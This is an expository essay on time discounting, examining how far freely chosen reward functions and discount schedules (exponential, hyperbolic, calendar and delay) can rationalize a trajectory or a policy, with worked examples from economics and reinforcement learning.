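# Time preference and the rationalization of almost any policy

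## What does it mean to call behavior over time optimal?

Discounting means giving an outcome less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to describe saving and borrowing, and computer scientists use it to train agents that learn from reward. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time discounting" to cover any reason for caring less about a later consequence, including doubt about whether it will happen. They use "time preference" more narrowly, to mean preferring to have something good sooner rather than later.

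*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* describes the kind of choice that psychologists give volunteers, such as $100 now or $120 in a week. If money today has a weight of 1 and money in a week has a weight of w, then taking the $100 is worth 100 and waiting is worth 120w. Taking the $100 is optimal if w is below 5/6, or about 0.83, and waiting is optimal if w is above 5/6. An observer who picks the weight after seeing the choice can therefore always find one that makes the choice optimal.

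In the early 1990s, the US military offered more than 65,000 people leaving the service a choice between a lump sum and an annuity. The annuity was the better deal for anyone with a discount rate below the break-even rate, which exceeded 17 percent, but most took the lump sum. In *The Personal Discount Rate*, Pleeter and Warner (2001) used these choices to estimate personal discount rates, which ranged from zero to over 30 percent and varied with age, education and other factors. Inferring a rate this way requires assuming that the weight people put on later money determined their choice. A sergeant who needed a deposit for a house, or who doubted that the payments would continue, might have taken the lump sum for that reason instead.

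### Trajectories and policies

For longer stretches of behavior, theorists describe the world as a set of states, the situations an agent can be in, and a set of actions available in them. Each action moves the agent to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, for how good it is when it occurs. A discount function d(t), also called a discount schedule, gives the weight on reward at time t. A trajectory is the one sequence of states and actions that actually occurs from a given start, and its value is the discounted sum

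G = d(0)·R(s₀, a₀) + d(1)·R(s₁, a₁) + d(2)·R(s₂, a₂) + …

where s is the state and a the action at each step. If chance plays a part, the agent maximizes the expected value of this sum. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, allow d to be any function with values between 0 and 1, as long as d(0) = 1.

A policy, written π, specifies what the agent does in every situation it could meet. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines it as a map from each possible history to an action. In the standard definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any state, including states the agent never reaches.

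Rationalizing behavior means supplying a reward function and a discount function that make it optimal. This is harder for a policy than for a trajectory. Suppose the person in the example can take either $100 today or an envelope. If she takes the envelope, in a week she can either cash it for $120 or keep it for another week and cash it for $130. She takes the $100. If reward is measured in dollars, discount weights of 0.1 on next week and 0.05 on the week after rationalize that trajectory, because they make the envelope worth at most $12 today.

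But her policy also covers what she would have done with the envelope she never picked up. If she would have kept it until the second week, the weights 0.1 and 0.05 no longer fit her policy, because cashing the envelope early is worth 12 and keeping it only 6.5. Weights of 0.8 and 0.75 do fit, because keeping it is worth 97.5 and cashing it early 96, both less than the $100. An observer who sees only what she did can't tell that the first pair is wrong. To learn her policy, the observer would have to put her in the other situation or find out how she decides.

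### Samuelson's model

The discounted sum in its usual form goes back to the American economist Paul Samuelson's 1937 article "A Note on Measurement of Utility". Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson considered choice over time only as a means of measuring how much satisfaction people get from income.

Samuelson imagined a person who receives a sum of money and spends it over a period, with the unspent part earning interest. This person maximizes

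J = ∫ U(x(t))·γᵗ dt

where x(t) is the rate of spending at time t, U is the utility of spending at that rate, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. (Samuelson wrote the weight as an exponential with a constant rate, which comes to the same thing.) Utility here plays the part of reward. Given γ and the interest rate, an economist can work backward from the observed spending to the shape of U. Samuelson even suggested a way to find the discount rate itself: vary the interest rate until the person spends at an even pace. At that point interest exactly offsets discounting.

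All of this depends on the person maximizing such an integral, an assumption Samuelson called "completely arbitrary". He used a constant rate "for simplicity". He also denied that the model had normative force, writing that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed". The British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, who had used discounting in 1928, called the practice "ethically indefensible".

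Economists adopted the model anyway, both as a description of people and as a standard for public policy. Frederick and colleagues attribute this largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound-interest formula, and say no body of evidence had shown it to be valid. The economist Tjalling Koopmans added to the model's standing in 1960 by deriving it from a set of axioms, though he did not claim the axioms were realistic either.

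Computer scientists adopted the same formula for partly different reasons. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, a γ below 1 keeps endless sums of rewards finite and helps the learning calculations settle on a single answer. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), economists treat γ as part of an agent's preferences, while reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a setting for the user to tune. A γ in a program's code may therefore reflect an engineer's convenience more than the finished agent's goals.

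### Kinds of discount schedule

The exponential form is one option among many. The table gives the weights for the first five steps under four schedules.

| Schedule | Rule | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γᵗ, with γ = 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt), with k = 0.25 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Bounded horizon | 1 up to t = 2, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
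| Arbitrary | none | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 |

Exponential weights lose the same share at every step, here a fifth. Hyperbolic weights also lose a fifth at the first step, but then lose a sixth, a seventh and an eighth in the next three steps. Psychologists often fit hyperbolic weights to the choices of people and animals. These weights shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so an endless stream of rewards can have infinite value. Skalse and Abate mostly avoid this problem by considering only tasks that are sure to end.

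Some ordinary preferences have the shape of the arbitrary row, even though that row looks perverse. The economist Robert Strotz gave the example of champagne ordered for a birthday. The buyer values it far less if it arrives late, so weights that peak on the birthday would describe this buyer well enough.

They would do so only if the peak stays on the birthday, however, and that depends on what t counts from, which the table omits. A calendar schedule attaches weights to fixed dates, so each date has the same weight whenever the agent decides. A delay schedule attaches weights to the wait from the moment of decision, so the weights shift to later dates as time passes. Bounded horizons come in both kinds. Lattimore and Hutter distinguish an agent with a fixed lifetime, which ignores everything after a certain date, from one with a constant horizon, which always looks the same number of steps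 ahead. Many game-playing programs behave like agents with a constant horizon because they search to a fixed depth.

The weights 1, 0.8 and 0.75 rationalized the woman's policy as a calendar schedule, but they don't as a delay schedule. When next week comes, the $130 is one week away and gets a weight of 0.8. Keeping the envelope is then worth 104, less than the $120 on offer, so she would cash it and abandon the plan she preferred a week earlier, although she has learned nothing new. Such reversals are the best-known feature of hyperbolic discounting.

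*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) expresses the distinction between calendar and delay schedules using a function D(s, t), the weight that an agent deciding at time s gives to a reward at time t. Under a calendar schedule, D(s, t) = D(s, u)·D(u, t) for any time u between s and t. Under a delay schedule, D depends only on the difference t − s. Given mild conditions, only exponential discounting has both properties, so people who use it rarely need to say which kind of schedule they mean.

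General calendar schedules are still in use. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), a theoretical study of a general-purpose learning agent, extends its results to sequences of non-negative weights on time steps, provided the weights fall off faster than an exponential schedule.

### What a rationalizer may vary

Someone who wants to rationalize a behavior can adjust the discount schedule, the reward function, what reward may depend on, how the agent treats its later selves, and what the agent believes. Each adjustment can partly substitute for the others.

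Different combinations of discount schedule and reward can produce the same choices between single dated prizes. Suppose one person's reward equals dollars, and each week of delay multiplies it by 0.8. Then $100 now is worth 100 and $120 in a week is worth 96. Suppose a second person's reward is the square root of dollars, and the weekly multiplier is 0.894, the square root of 0.8. The values are then 10 and 9.8. Both people prefer the $100 now, and they would agree on any other pair of dated prizes, though the second person seems to discount only half as steeply. Fievet cites a general result of this kind, due to Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, and concludes that the discount rate alone cannot be read as a preference for the present.

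The reward may also change while the agent waits. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) reduces a wide range of such problems to one rule, which is to wait as long as the reward's proportional growth rate exceeds the discount rate and act when the two are equal. An agent that refuses to wait may discount steeply or expect the reward to grow slowly, and an observer can't tell which from the choice alone. In the paper's model of retirement, people who discount identically stop work at different ages only because their wages follow different paths.

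The preferences a reward can express depend on what the reward may take into account. Lattimore and Hutter describe a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes having the same dish two nights running. Capturing this preference requires a reward that depends on last night's dish as well as tonight's. If reward may depend on the date, a separate calendar schedule of weights is unnecessary, because the reward for each date can include that date's weight. If reward may depend on the entire history, we come close to the well-known claim that every policy maximizes some utility function.

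With a delay schedule, the rationalizer must also decide how the agent handles its own changes of mind. Skalse and Abate define three possibilities. A resolute agent sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. A naïve agent makes a new plan at each step and follows it for only that step, without expecting to replan. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and chooses the best action given that prediction.

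Two agents with the same rewards and delay weights can make opposite choices. In the envelope example, now with weights of 0.95 for one week and 0.75 for two, a naïve agent turns down the $100 because it plans to cash the envelope for $120 next week, which is worth 120 × 0.95 = 114 today. A sophisticated agent foresees that next week it will prefer to keep the envelope for another week, since 130 × 0.95 = 123.5 is more than 120. It takes the $100 because an envelope kept for two weeks is worth only 130 × 0.75 = 97.5 today.

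Beliefs about survival can produce the same behavior as impatience, too. Lattimore and Hutter mention that one can read γ as the chance of surviving each step. Someone who values later rewards as much as immediate ones, but expects only an 80 percent chance of surviving each week to collect them, will act like someone who is sure to survive and discounts by a factor of 0.8 each week.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, face most of these ambiguities at once. They study language models playing games about shared resources, where an apparently selfish move may come from the model's preferences, heavy discounting, planning only one step ahead, or a wrong belief about the other player. In their framework, planning one step ahead gives the same action values as a discount factor of zero. They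 therefore estimate preferences together with discounting and several kinds of decision error, so that mistakes do not automatically count as preferences.

A fitted discount rate can also hide the absence of a stable preference. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models choices between sooner and later rewards and found discount rates (k) below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people, which suggests patience. But in another test, where only the sooner reward could meet a deadline, one small model, Qwen3-4B, still picked the later reward about half the time. Its answer depended largely on the order of the options.

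In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal under every discount schedule. It meets the definition of a rationalization as fully as Samuelson's integral does, though nobody would take it as an account of what an agent wants. When a goal and a discount schedule fit what an agent did, how much of the fit comes from the agent, and how much from the freedom to choose the goal and schedule?

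## Which behavior can a freely chosen discount schedule make optimal?

Samuelson fixed the discount schedule and inferred a person's utility function from her spending. An economist can instead fix the utility function and infer the schedule from the spending. This nearly always works when the person is choosing how to spread a sum of money over time.

Suppose a woman has a sum W to spend over several days. On day t she buys c(t) units of food at price p(t), and her reward for the day is ln c(t), the natural logarithm of what she eats. Economists often use the logarithm because each extra unit then adds less than the one before. She maximizes

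d(0)·ln c(0) + d(1)·ln c(1) + d(2)·ln c(2) + …

while spending no more than W in total.

A small extra purchase on day t adds d(t)/c(t) per unit to this sum and costs p(t) per unit, so each extra dollar adds d(t)/(p(t)·c(t)). Under the best plan that figure is the same for every day. If it were higher on Tuesday than on Monday, she would gain by moving a little money from Monday to Tuesday. It follows that

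d(t) ∝ p(t)·c(t)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The right-hand side is just the money she spends on day t. To find a schedule that makes her spending optimal, the economist writes down what she spent each day and rescales the figures so that the first is 1.

Say she has $10, food costs $1 a unit, and over three days she buys 2, 5 and 3 units. The weights are then 1, 2.5 and 1.5. An extra dollar adds 0.5 to her total whichever day she spends it (1/2, 2.5/5 and 1.5/3), so she can't gain by moving money between days. If she moved one unit from the second day to the first, her total would fall from 6.36 to 6.21. The same method works for any other path, as long as she buys something every day and spends all the money.

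A discount schedule can be fitted to her spending because it has one adjustable weight for each fact to be explained. She spent $10 in all, so two of her purchases determine the third, and setting the first weight to 1 leaves two weights to choose. The schedule is her spending record in different units, and so far we have learned nothing else about her from it.

### A second budget

The schedule becomes testable when she faces new prices. Suppose she again has $10, but food costs $2 a unit on the second day. With weights of 1, 2.5 and 1.5, she should still spend $2, $5 and $3, which now buys 2, 2.5 and 3 units. If she buys 1, 4 and 1 instead, either the schedule is wrong or her reward is not logarithmic.

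The economist may well blame the reward function, because others fit the first budget equally well, each with its own discount schedule. The table shows what three of them imply.

| Reward from c units | Weights fitted to 2, 5, 3 | Predicted purchases when the middle price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| √c | 1, 1.58, 1.22 | 2.67, 1.67, 4.00 |
| ln c | 1, 2.50, 1.50 | 2.00, 2.50, 3.00 |
| −1/c | 1, 6.25, 2.25 | 1.66, 2.93, 2.49 |

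With the square root, she cuts her second-day purchases sharply when the price goes up. With −1/c, which makes very small meals very bad, she cuts them less and raises her spending on that day from $5 to about $5.86. It takes two budgets to tell the three accounts apart. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) surveys conditions that let economists test such models on purchases at varying prices.

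### A rule for every level of wealth

The schedule 1, 2.5, 1.5 also rationalizes trajectories other than this one. The woman spends a fifth of her money on the first day, five eighths of what remains on the second, and the rest on the third. The same weights make this rule optimal if she starts with $100, or if she finds $4 after the first day. In the second case, she has $12 left and spends $7.50 and then $4.50, again in a ratio of 2.5 to 1.5.

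Feigenbaum (2015), in *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models*, considers a household that knows how long it will live, what it will earn and what interest rates will be, and that can borrow against future income. At each age t, the household spends a share m(t) of its lifetime wealth, which is its savings plus the present value of its future income. The paper proves that any pattern of positive shares that uses up this wealth by the end of life is optimal under some calendar schedule, provided the reward function belongs to a standard family that includes all three in the table.

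Feigenbaum works in continuous time. With separate periods and logarithmic reward, the schedule is

d(t) ∝ m(t)·(1 − m(0))·(1 − m(1))·…·(1 − m(t−1))

which is the share of the original wealth that goes on period t. The woman's shares of 0.2, 0.625 and 1 give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, or 1, 2.5 and 1.5 after rescaling.

This is a stronger result than the one for a single path, because a spending rule is a kind of policy. It covers incomes the household never receives, and one schedule serves for all of them. With logarithmic reward the schedule doesn't depend on interest rates either. (Feigenbaum also shows that some households that keep revising their plans spend exactly as these consistent ones do.)

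The requirement that spending be a share of wealth does rule out some behavior, though. Suppose the woman's $10 arrives as $2, $5 and $3, food always costs $1 a unit, and she spends each payment the day she gets it. She would do the same if the money came as $5, $3 and $2. A discount schedule can fit either spending path on its own. But if she can borrow and save without interest, both income streams let her afford the same meals, so a schedule and reward function that make $2, $5, $3 her single best plan under one stream also make it her single best plan under the other. No schedule therefore rationalizes her policy of spending each payment when it arrives, unless she is indifferent between the two plans. An economist would more likely conclude that she can't borrow, and a household that can't borrow falls outside Feigenbaum's model.

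### Restricting the schedule

Weights of 1, 2.5 and 1.5 are odd for a discount schedule because the second day counts for more than the first. Most economists think a discount function should decrease, but Feigenbaum points out that nothing technical requires this when the horizon is finite. Weights that rise and then fall might even have a biological basis, since evolution could plausibly have led people to put more weight on consumption in the years when they are likely to be having and raising children.

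Other authors exclude weights that rise over time. Dietz and Matei (2013), in *Spaces for agreement*, define a class of all positive discount functions but set it aside as "of little interest", because they take some preference for the present as given. Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, consider only weights that never rise, though they acknowledge that their assumptions are "not without loss". Discounting can also be read as risk, an interpretation that *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) mentions. If each weight is the chance that the task is still going at that date, the weights can never rise.

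These restrictions exclude a lot. The amounts 2, 3 and 5 can be arranged in six orders. With constant prices and logarithmic reward, the schedules can make the following orders optimal.

| Allowed weights | Orders that can be optimal |
|---|---|
| Any positive weights | All six |
| No later weight above the first | 5, 3, 2 and 5, 2, 3 |
| Weights that never rise | 5, 3, 2 |
| Exponential | None |

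The second row matches the definition in Skalse and Abate. The exponential row is empty because exponential weights would require each amount to be the same multiple of the one before. Weights that never rise allow one of the T! possible orders of T different amounts, which is one in 3,628,800 for ten amounts.

So the claim that discounting can rationalize any path of spending depends on letting the weights rise. A high interest rate can partly substitute for rising weights, because it makes later purchases cheaper in today's money and the weights depend on money spent rather than units bought. To fit 2, 5, 3 with weights that never rise, a unit of food on the second day would have to cost at most 40 percent of its first-day price in today's money, which requires an interest rate of at least 150 percent a day.

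A further restriction is decreasing impatience, which means the ratio d(t+1)/d(t) never falls as t grows. Exponential and hyperbolic schedules both have this property. Chambers and colleagues show that a single choice can refute it. Suppose $100 earns 10 percent a week, and someone can either leave all of it for a week and receive $110, or take $50 now and leave $50 for two weeks, which pays $60.50. If reward is measured in dollars, anyone with decreasing impatience likes the second option at least as well. Someone with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 prefers the first, because it is worth 88 and the second only 80.25.

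A looser schedule lets the discount weight depend on the size of the reward as well as its date. Noor and Takeoka (2022), in *Supplement to "Optimal Discounting"*, show that every preference over streams of at least four payments has a discounted-utility form of this kind if it meets the following assumptions. The preference is complete, consistent and continuous, more is better, and sooner is no worse. A person comparing two streams also ignores the dates on which both pay the same. In the proof, they use these assumptions to give each amount at each date its own value. They then define the discount weight for $100 in a week as the value of $100 in a week divided by the value of $100 now. Such a weight always exists under these assumptions, so finding one is no evidence for discounting beyond what the assumptions already contain.

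### Fixed rewards

The recipe for spending paths works only if each extra unit adds less reward than the one before. If the woman's reward were simply the number of units she ate, her best plan would be to spend everything on the day with the highest weight per dollar of price. Buying 2, 5 and 3 would be optimal only if all three days tied, and then every other way of spending the $10 would be optimal too.

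A discount schedule can make even fewer choices optimal when the agent picks from a list of options with fixed rewards. For example, suppose one option pays 3 today and nothing tomorrow, written (3, 0), and the other two are (0, 3) and (1, 1). If today has a weight of 1 and tomorrow has a weight of d, the options are worth 3, 3d and 1 + d. For the third to be optimal, 1 + d must be at least 3, which requires d to be at least 2. It must also be at least 3d, which requires d to be at most 0.5. No value of d meets both conditions, so no discount schedule makes (1, 1) optimal.

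Now change the third option to (2, 2), which is worth 2 + 2d. It is optimal whenever d is between 0.5 and 2.

Neither (3, 0) nor (0, 3) beats (1, 1) on both dates. A coin toss between them pays 1.5 on average on each date, so it beats (1, 1) but not (2, 2). In general, with a finite number of dates, an option is optimal for some non-negative weights, not all zero, exactly when no mixture of the available options gives a higher expected reward on every date.

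*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses the rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) in an example adapted from White (1982), where the two numbers in each pair are rewards on two objectives rather than at two dates. The condition is familiar from game theory. A discounted sum has the same form as an expected utility, with dates in place of states of the world and weights in place of probabilities. By a theorem in *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011), a strategy in a finite two-player game is a best reply to some belief about the opponent exactly when no mixture of strategies does strictly better against every strategy the opponent might play. Here, dates correspond to the opponent's strategies, and the discount schedule corresponds to the belief.

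In one half of the proof, a mixture of options is higher than the original option on every date, so it has a higher weighted sum under any non-negative weights that aren't all zero. The mixture's weighted sum is an average of the sums for the options in it, so at least one of those options must beat the original. *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (2024) proves this result and its converse for beliefs in games.

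The other half uses geometry. Each option is a point whose coordinates are its rewards on each date, and x is the option in question. The mixtures of all the options fill a region without dents or holes, and so do the points that are better than x on every date. If no mixture is better than x on every date, the two regions don't overlap, and the separating hyperplane theorem gives a flat boundary between them, which is a straight line if there are two dates. This boundary passes through x, and its slope gives the weights. The weights can't be negative, because the region of better points extends without limit toward more reward on each date. Every option lies on or below the boundary, so none has a higher weighted sum than x.

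Some of the weights may be zero. If the options are (3, 0) and (3, 1), the first is optimal only when tomorrow has zero weight. The *Primer* has a second version of the theorem that excludes zero weights. In that version, an option is optimal for some positive weights exactly when no mixture does at least as well on every date and better on some date.

Spending paths avoid this problem because money is divisible and spending has diminishing returns. The average of two affordable plans is also affordable, and its reward each day is at least the average of theirs, so tossing a coin between them is never better than following the average plan. *A Multicriteria Macroeconomic Model with Intertemporal Equity and Spatial Spillovers* (2019) states the general result for problems with several objectives. If the objectives have diminishing returns, every option that can't be improved on one objective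 without loss on another maximizes some weighted sum of the objectives. Otherwise, weighted sums miss some of these options.

A person can reasonably choose (1, 1). The survey of multi-objective problems describes a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with less of both. The owner picks the third to keep different clients at least partly happy, and there may be no fixed prices for the minerals that would explain this choice. Someone who chooses (1, 1) may likewise want to eat on both days. If the numbers are meals and the reward is the square root of the number of meals, the options become (1.73, 0), (0, 1.73) and (1, 1). With equal weights they are worth 1.73, 1.73 and 2, so the third is best. A freely chosen discount schedule therefore fails to make (1, 1) optimal only when the reward can't change.

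For weights that never rise, the same condition applies to running totals. With two dates,

d(0)·x(0) + d(1)·x(1) = (d(0) − d(1))·x(0) + d(1)·(x(0) + x(1))

and neither multiplier on the right is negative. What counts is how much reward has arrived by each date. The running totals of (0, 3) are 0 and 3, and those of (2, 2) are 2 and 4, so no one with such weights would choose (0, 3) when (2, 2) is on offer. Dietz and Matei build on comparisons like this to look for investments, such as cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, that people with very different discount rates should all prefer.

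### A robot in two rooms

The condition on mixtures applies to one of the trajectories available from a given start, but a policy has to be optimal from every start. A simple case shows how much harder that is.

A robot lives in two rooms, A and B. At each step it can stay or move to the other room, and its reward depends only on the room it is in. We watch it start in A and switch rooms at every step, so it is in B on odd dates and in A on even ones.

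Suppose the reward is 1 in B and 0 in A, and only odd dates have weight. (The weight on date 0 can be anything, since the robot can't change where it starts.) The robot is in B on every odd date, so its trajectory is optimal. Moving to B and staying there would also be optimal, because the robot would still be in B on every odd date.

No schedule of non-negative weights can remove these ties. If B is the better room and some later even date has a positive weight, staying in B beats switching. If A is the better room, the same goes for staying in A. If the rooms are equally good, everything ties.

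Negative weights do remove them. Suppose the schedule is 1, 0.9, −0.81, 0.73, −0.66 and so on, where each weight after the second is −0.9 times the one before. Being in B adds to the total on odd dates and subtracts from it on even dates, so switching at every step is the only optimal trajectory from A. It is hard to call this discounting, however, because a negative weight turns a good room into a bad one rather than making later reward matter less. In effect, the robot has a goal that reverses every step.

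Suppose the robot starts in B instead. If it always switches, it goes to A at date 1, back to B at date 2, and so on. But under the schedule that made switching uniquely optimal from A, the robot's best policy is to be in B on odd dates and in A on even ones. It should therefore stay in B for one step and then begin switching, so "always switch" is optimal under that schedule only if the robot starts in A. In general, schedules that treat dates differently tend to favor policies that depend on the date. Gan, Hennes and colleagues note in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* that an agent can do as well as possible with a policy that ignores the date when the discount factor is constant, but that this stops being true once the factor varies.

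No other calendar schedule does better. The robot can reach either room from either room, and the reward doesn't depend on how it got there, so at date 0 it faces the same possible futures wherever it starts. If "always switch" is optimal from both rooms, then B, A, B, A, … and A, B, A, B, … are both best possible futures. Because the robot can choose its room separately for each date, each of these futures must have a best room on every date. But they never have the same room on the same date, so the two rooms must be equally good on every date. This happens only if the rewards are equal or all the later weights are zero, and in either case the robot is indifferent about everything it does.

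A delay schedule doesn't help either. At each step, the robot chooses which room to be in next. If it prefers B next when it is in A, it has no reason to prefer A next when it is in B.

If the reward can depend on the action as well as the room, the difficulty disappears. If the robot gets 0 for switching and −1 for staying, "always switch" is the only optimal policy under any schedule of positive weights. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses this construction to show that a reward function can single out any set of acceptable actions in each state. The reward just describes what the robot does, and the choice of discount schedule makes no difference. This kind of reward still can't express "always go in the same direction, whichever one you like", because a policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must also be optimal. It also can't make playing rock, paper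 and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

Over ten moves, a robot that starts in A can follow 1,024 different trajectories. If reward depends only on the room, the rooms differ in reward, and every weight is positive, only two of these trajectories can be optimal: going to B and staying there, or never leaving A. If weights can be negative, each of the 1,024 is the only optimal trajectory under some schedule, because each move has its own weight and the sign of that weight determines which room is better on that date.

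A policy that can depend on the date specifies where the robot goes from each room at each of the ten moves, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible policies. A schedule can make a policy the only optimal one if and only if, at each move, the policy sends the robot to the same room regardless of which room it is in. Only 1,024 policies, about one in a thousand, meet this condition. It is therefore fair to say that a free schedule can rationalize "almost any behavior" if behavior means one record of what an agent did and the weights can rise, vanish or turn negative as needed. The claim is false if behavior also includes what the agent would have done in other situations.

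## What more does hyperbolic discounting allow?

The hyperbolic schedule 1/(1 + kt) has only one adjustable number, k, but it can explain some behavior that no calendar schedule can, even one with freely chosen weights. This is because psychologists use it as a delay schedule, so a person's plans can change as time passes, and what she does depends on how she handles the change.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013) note in *General Time Consistent Discounting* that many people would rather have $20 now than $50 in three weeks, but prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years. If reward equals the dollar amount and k is 1 per week, $50 in three weeks is worth 50/4, or 12.50, which is less than 20. Three years is 156 weeks, so $20 then is worth 20/157, or 0.13, and $50 three weeks later is worth 50/160, or 0.31. A three-week wait removes three quarters of a reward's value if it starts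 now, but only about 2 percent if it starts in three years.

Exponential discounting can't produce this pattern. Three extra weeks multiply a reward's value by γ³ wherever they fall, so the $50 is better in both pairs or in neither.

### Which schedules keep an agent to its plans?

If someone with these preferences keeps the same delay schedule for three years, she will reverse her preference and take the $20 once it is available immediately. In the 1950s Strotz, the economist with the champagne example, proved that exponential schedules are the only ones that never lead to such a reversal.

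With k = 0.25, the first day of waiting multiplies a reward's value by 0.8 and the second by 0.83. Suppose an agent can have $82 tomorrow or $100 the day after. Today these are worth 65.6 and 66.7 to it, so it plans to wait for the $100. Tomorrow they will be worth 82 and 80, so it will take the $82. Whenever two of the multipliers differ, some offer will produce this reversal, because the ratio of the two prizes can be set between them. Only a schedule that reduces value by the same proportion at every step prevents all such reversals.

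Lattimore and Hutter consider a more general agent, which may have a different set of weights at every age. They prove that its plans stay the same in every environment if and only if its weights at each later age are its original weights for the remaining dates, multiplied by some positive constant. Every calendar schedule meets this condition, so requiring an agent to be time-consistent excludes none of the arbitrary schedules in the previous section. The schedule 1, 2.5, 1.5, for example, is as consistent as an exponential one, because the agent still values the second and third days in the ratio 2.5 to 1.5 when the second day comes.

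They also show that small inconsistencies do little harm. Judged by its original standards, an agent that changes its mind loses at most the sum of the step-to-step changes in its weights, plus an arbitrarily small term for the distant future. So rounding errors in a program that discounts exponentially can't add up to a large loss.

The people who prefer $20 now but $50 in the distant future state both preferences on the same day, so their answers don't show that any of them will change their minds. Yoram Halevy separated the relevant properties in 2015, and *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (Drouhin, 2019) builds on the distinction. Each property requires a person's preference between two dated rewards to stay the same under a different change.

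| Property | What moves later | Schedules that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | Both rewards, by the same amount | Exponential |
| Time invariance | Both rewards and the decision, by the same amount | Delay schedules |
| Time consistency | Only the decision | Calendar schedules |

Halevy proved that any two of these properties imply the third. The survey answers violate stationarity, so the respondents must lack time invariance, time consistency or both. A researcher would have to ask them again in three years to find out which. If a respondent then takes the $20, she is inconsistent, provided she has learned nothing new. If she still prefers the $50, she is consistent in this choice but has become more patient about a three-week wait.

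Drouhin describes a schedule that would produce the second outcome. At age t, the agent gives a reward at age s the weight t/s, which equals 1/(1 + delay/t). On any given day, the agent therefore looks like a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1/t, but k falls as the agent ages, at exactly the rate needed to preserve its plans. One week into its life, the agent has k = 1 and gives the survey answers above. Three years later, k is 1/157, the $50 is worth about $49, and the agent waits for it as planned. Another of Drouhin's consistent schedules gives more weight to spending in summer than in winter.

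### The gym

Skalse and Abate give an example in which a hyperbolic discounter's plans do change. An agent can go home, which ends the task, or buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1. Once it has a membership, it can go home for a reward of 0 or exercise for a reward of −16. If it exercises, it enjoys the benefits at the next step, for a reward of 30. The discount function is d(t) = 1/(1 + t), so the weights on the three successive rewards are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

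| Course | Value at the start | Value after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Go home | 0 | |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, exercise, enjoy | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

At the start, the best course is to buy a membership and exercise. Once the agent has bought it, going home is better.

Of the three types of agent from the first section, only the resolute agent buys the membership and exercises. The naïve agent buys it, intending to exercise, but then goes home. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would change its mind too and end up with −1 instead of 0, so it doesn't buy.

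The agent has no other courses available, so an observer who may choose the agent's type after it acts can rationalize anything it does, using the same reward function and discount schedule each time. None of the three explanations depends on a tie.

The naïve agent receives rewards of −1 and then 0, though it could have had 0 throughout by going home. No calendar schedule with a positive weight on the first date can make that trajectory optimal, whatever weights it gives later dates. If the reward function is fixed, naïve hyperbolic discounting therefore explains a trajectory that the free schedules of the previous section could not.

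Policies are again harder to rationalize than trajectories. A policy here specifies what the agent does at the start and what it would do if it had a membership, so there are four possible policies.

| At the start | With a membership | Who does this |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Exercise | The resolute agent |
| Buy | Go home | The naïve agent |
| Go home | Go home | The sophisticated agent |
| Go home | Exercise | None of the three |

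The last policy is sensible, since a membership may be worth using but not worth its price. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.56 would follow it. Once this agent has a membership, exercising is worth −16 + 16.8 = 0.8 to it, but at the start, buying a membership and then exercising is worth about −0.55.

Skalse and Abate prove that policies of all three types exist in any task that is sure to end, whatever the discount function. With exponential discounting, all three types are the same as ordinary optimal agents. With other schedules, a resolute agent may need a policy that depends on the date, like the robot in the previous section. (The choice of type also affects what an observer can infer about the reward function, a problem for a later section.)

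Naïve agents can lose much more than a membership fee. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can take a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the step after that, and so on, but can take only one. If it looks only one step ahead, it always prefers the next reward to the current one, so it waits forever and gets nothing. A calendar schedule could make waiting forever optimal only by giving every date a weight of zero.

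A sophisticated agent with the same short horizon does take a reward, but the theory doesn't determine which. The agent might take any reward offered at odd steps and wait at even ones, since at an odd step it knows that waiting would bring nothing within its horizon. It could equally do the reverse. The first policy brings a reward of 1/2 and the second 2/3, so an observer who knows the reward, the schedule and the type of agent still can't fully predict its behavior.

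### Hyperbolic agents in practice

Engineers who build hyperbolic discounters have to choose a type too. A hyperbolic schedule is a weighted average of exponential schedules with different discount factors. In 2019 William Fedus and colleagues used this to build game-playing agents that learned values under several discount factors and averaged those values. The agents weighted the values the same way at every step, so in effect they restarted the discounting each time, much as a naïve agent does.

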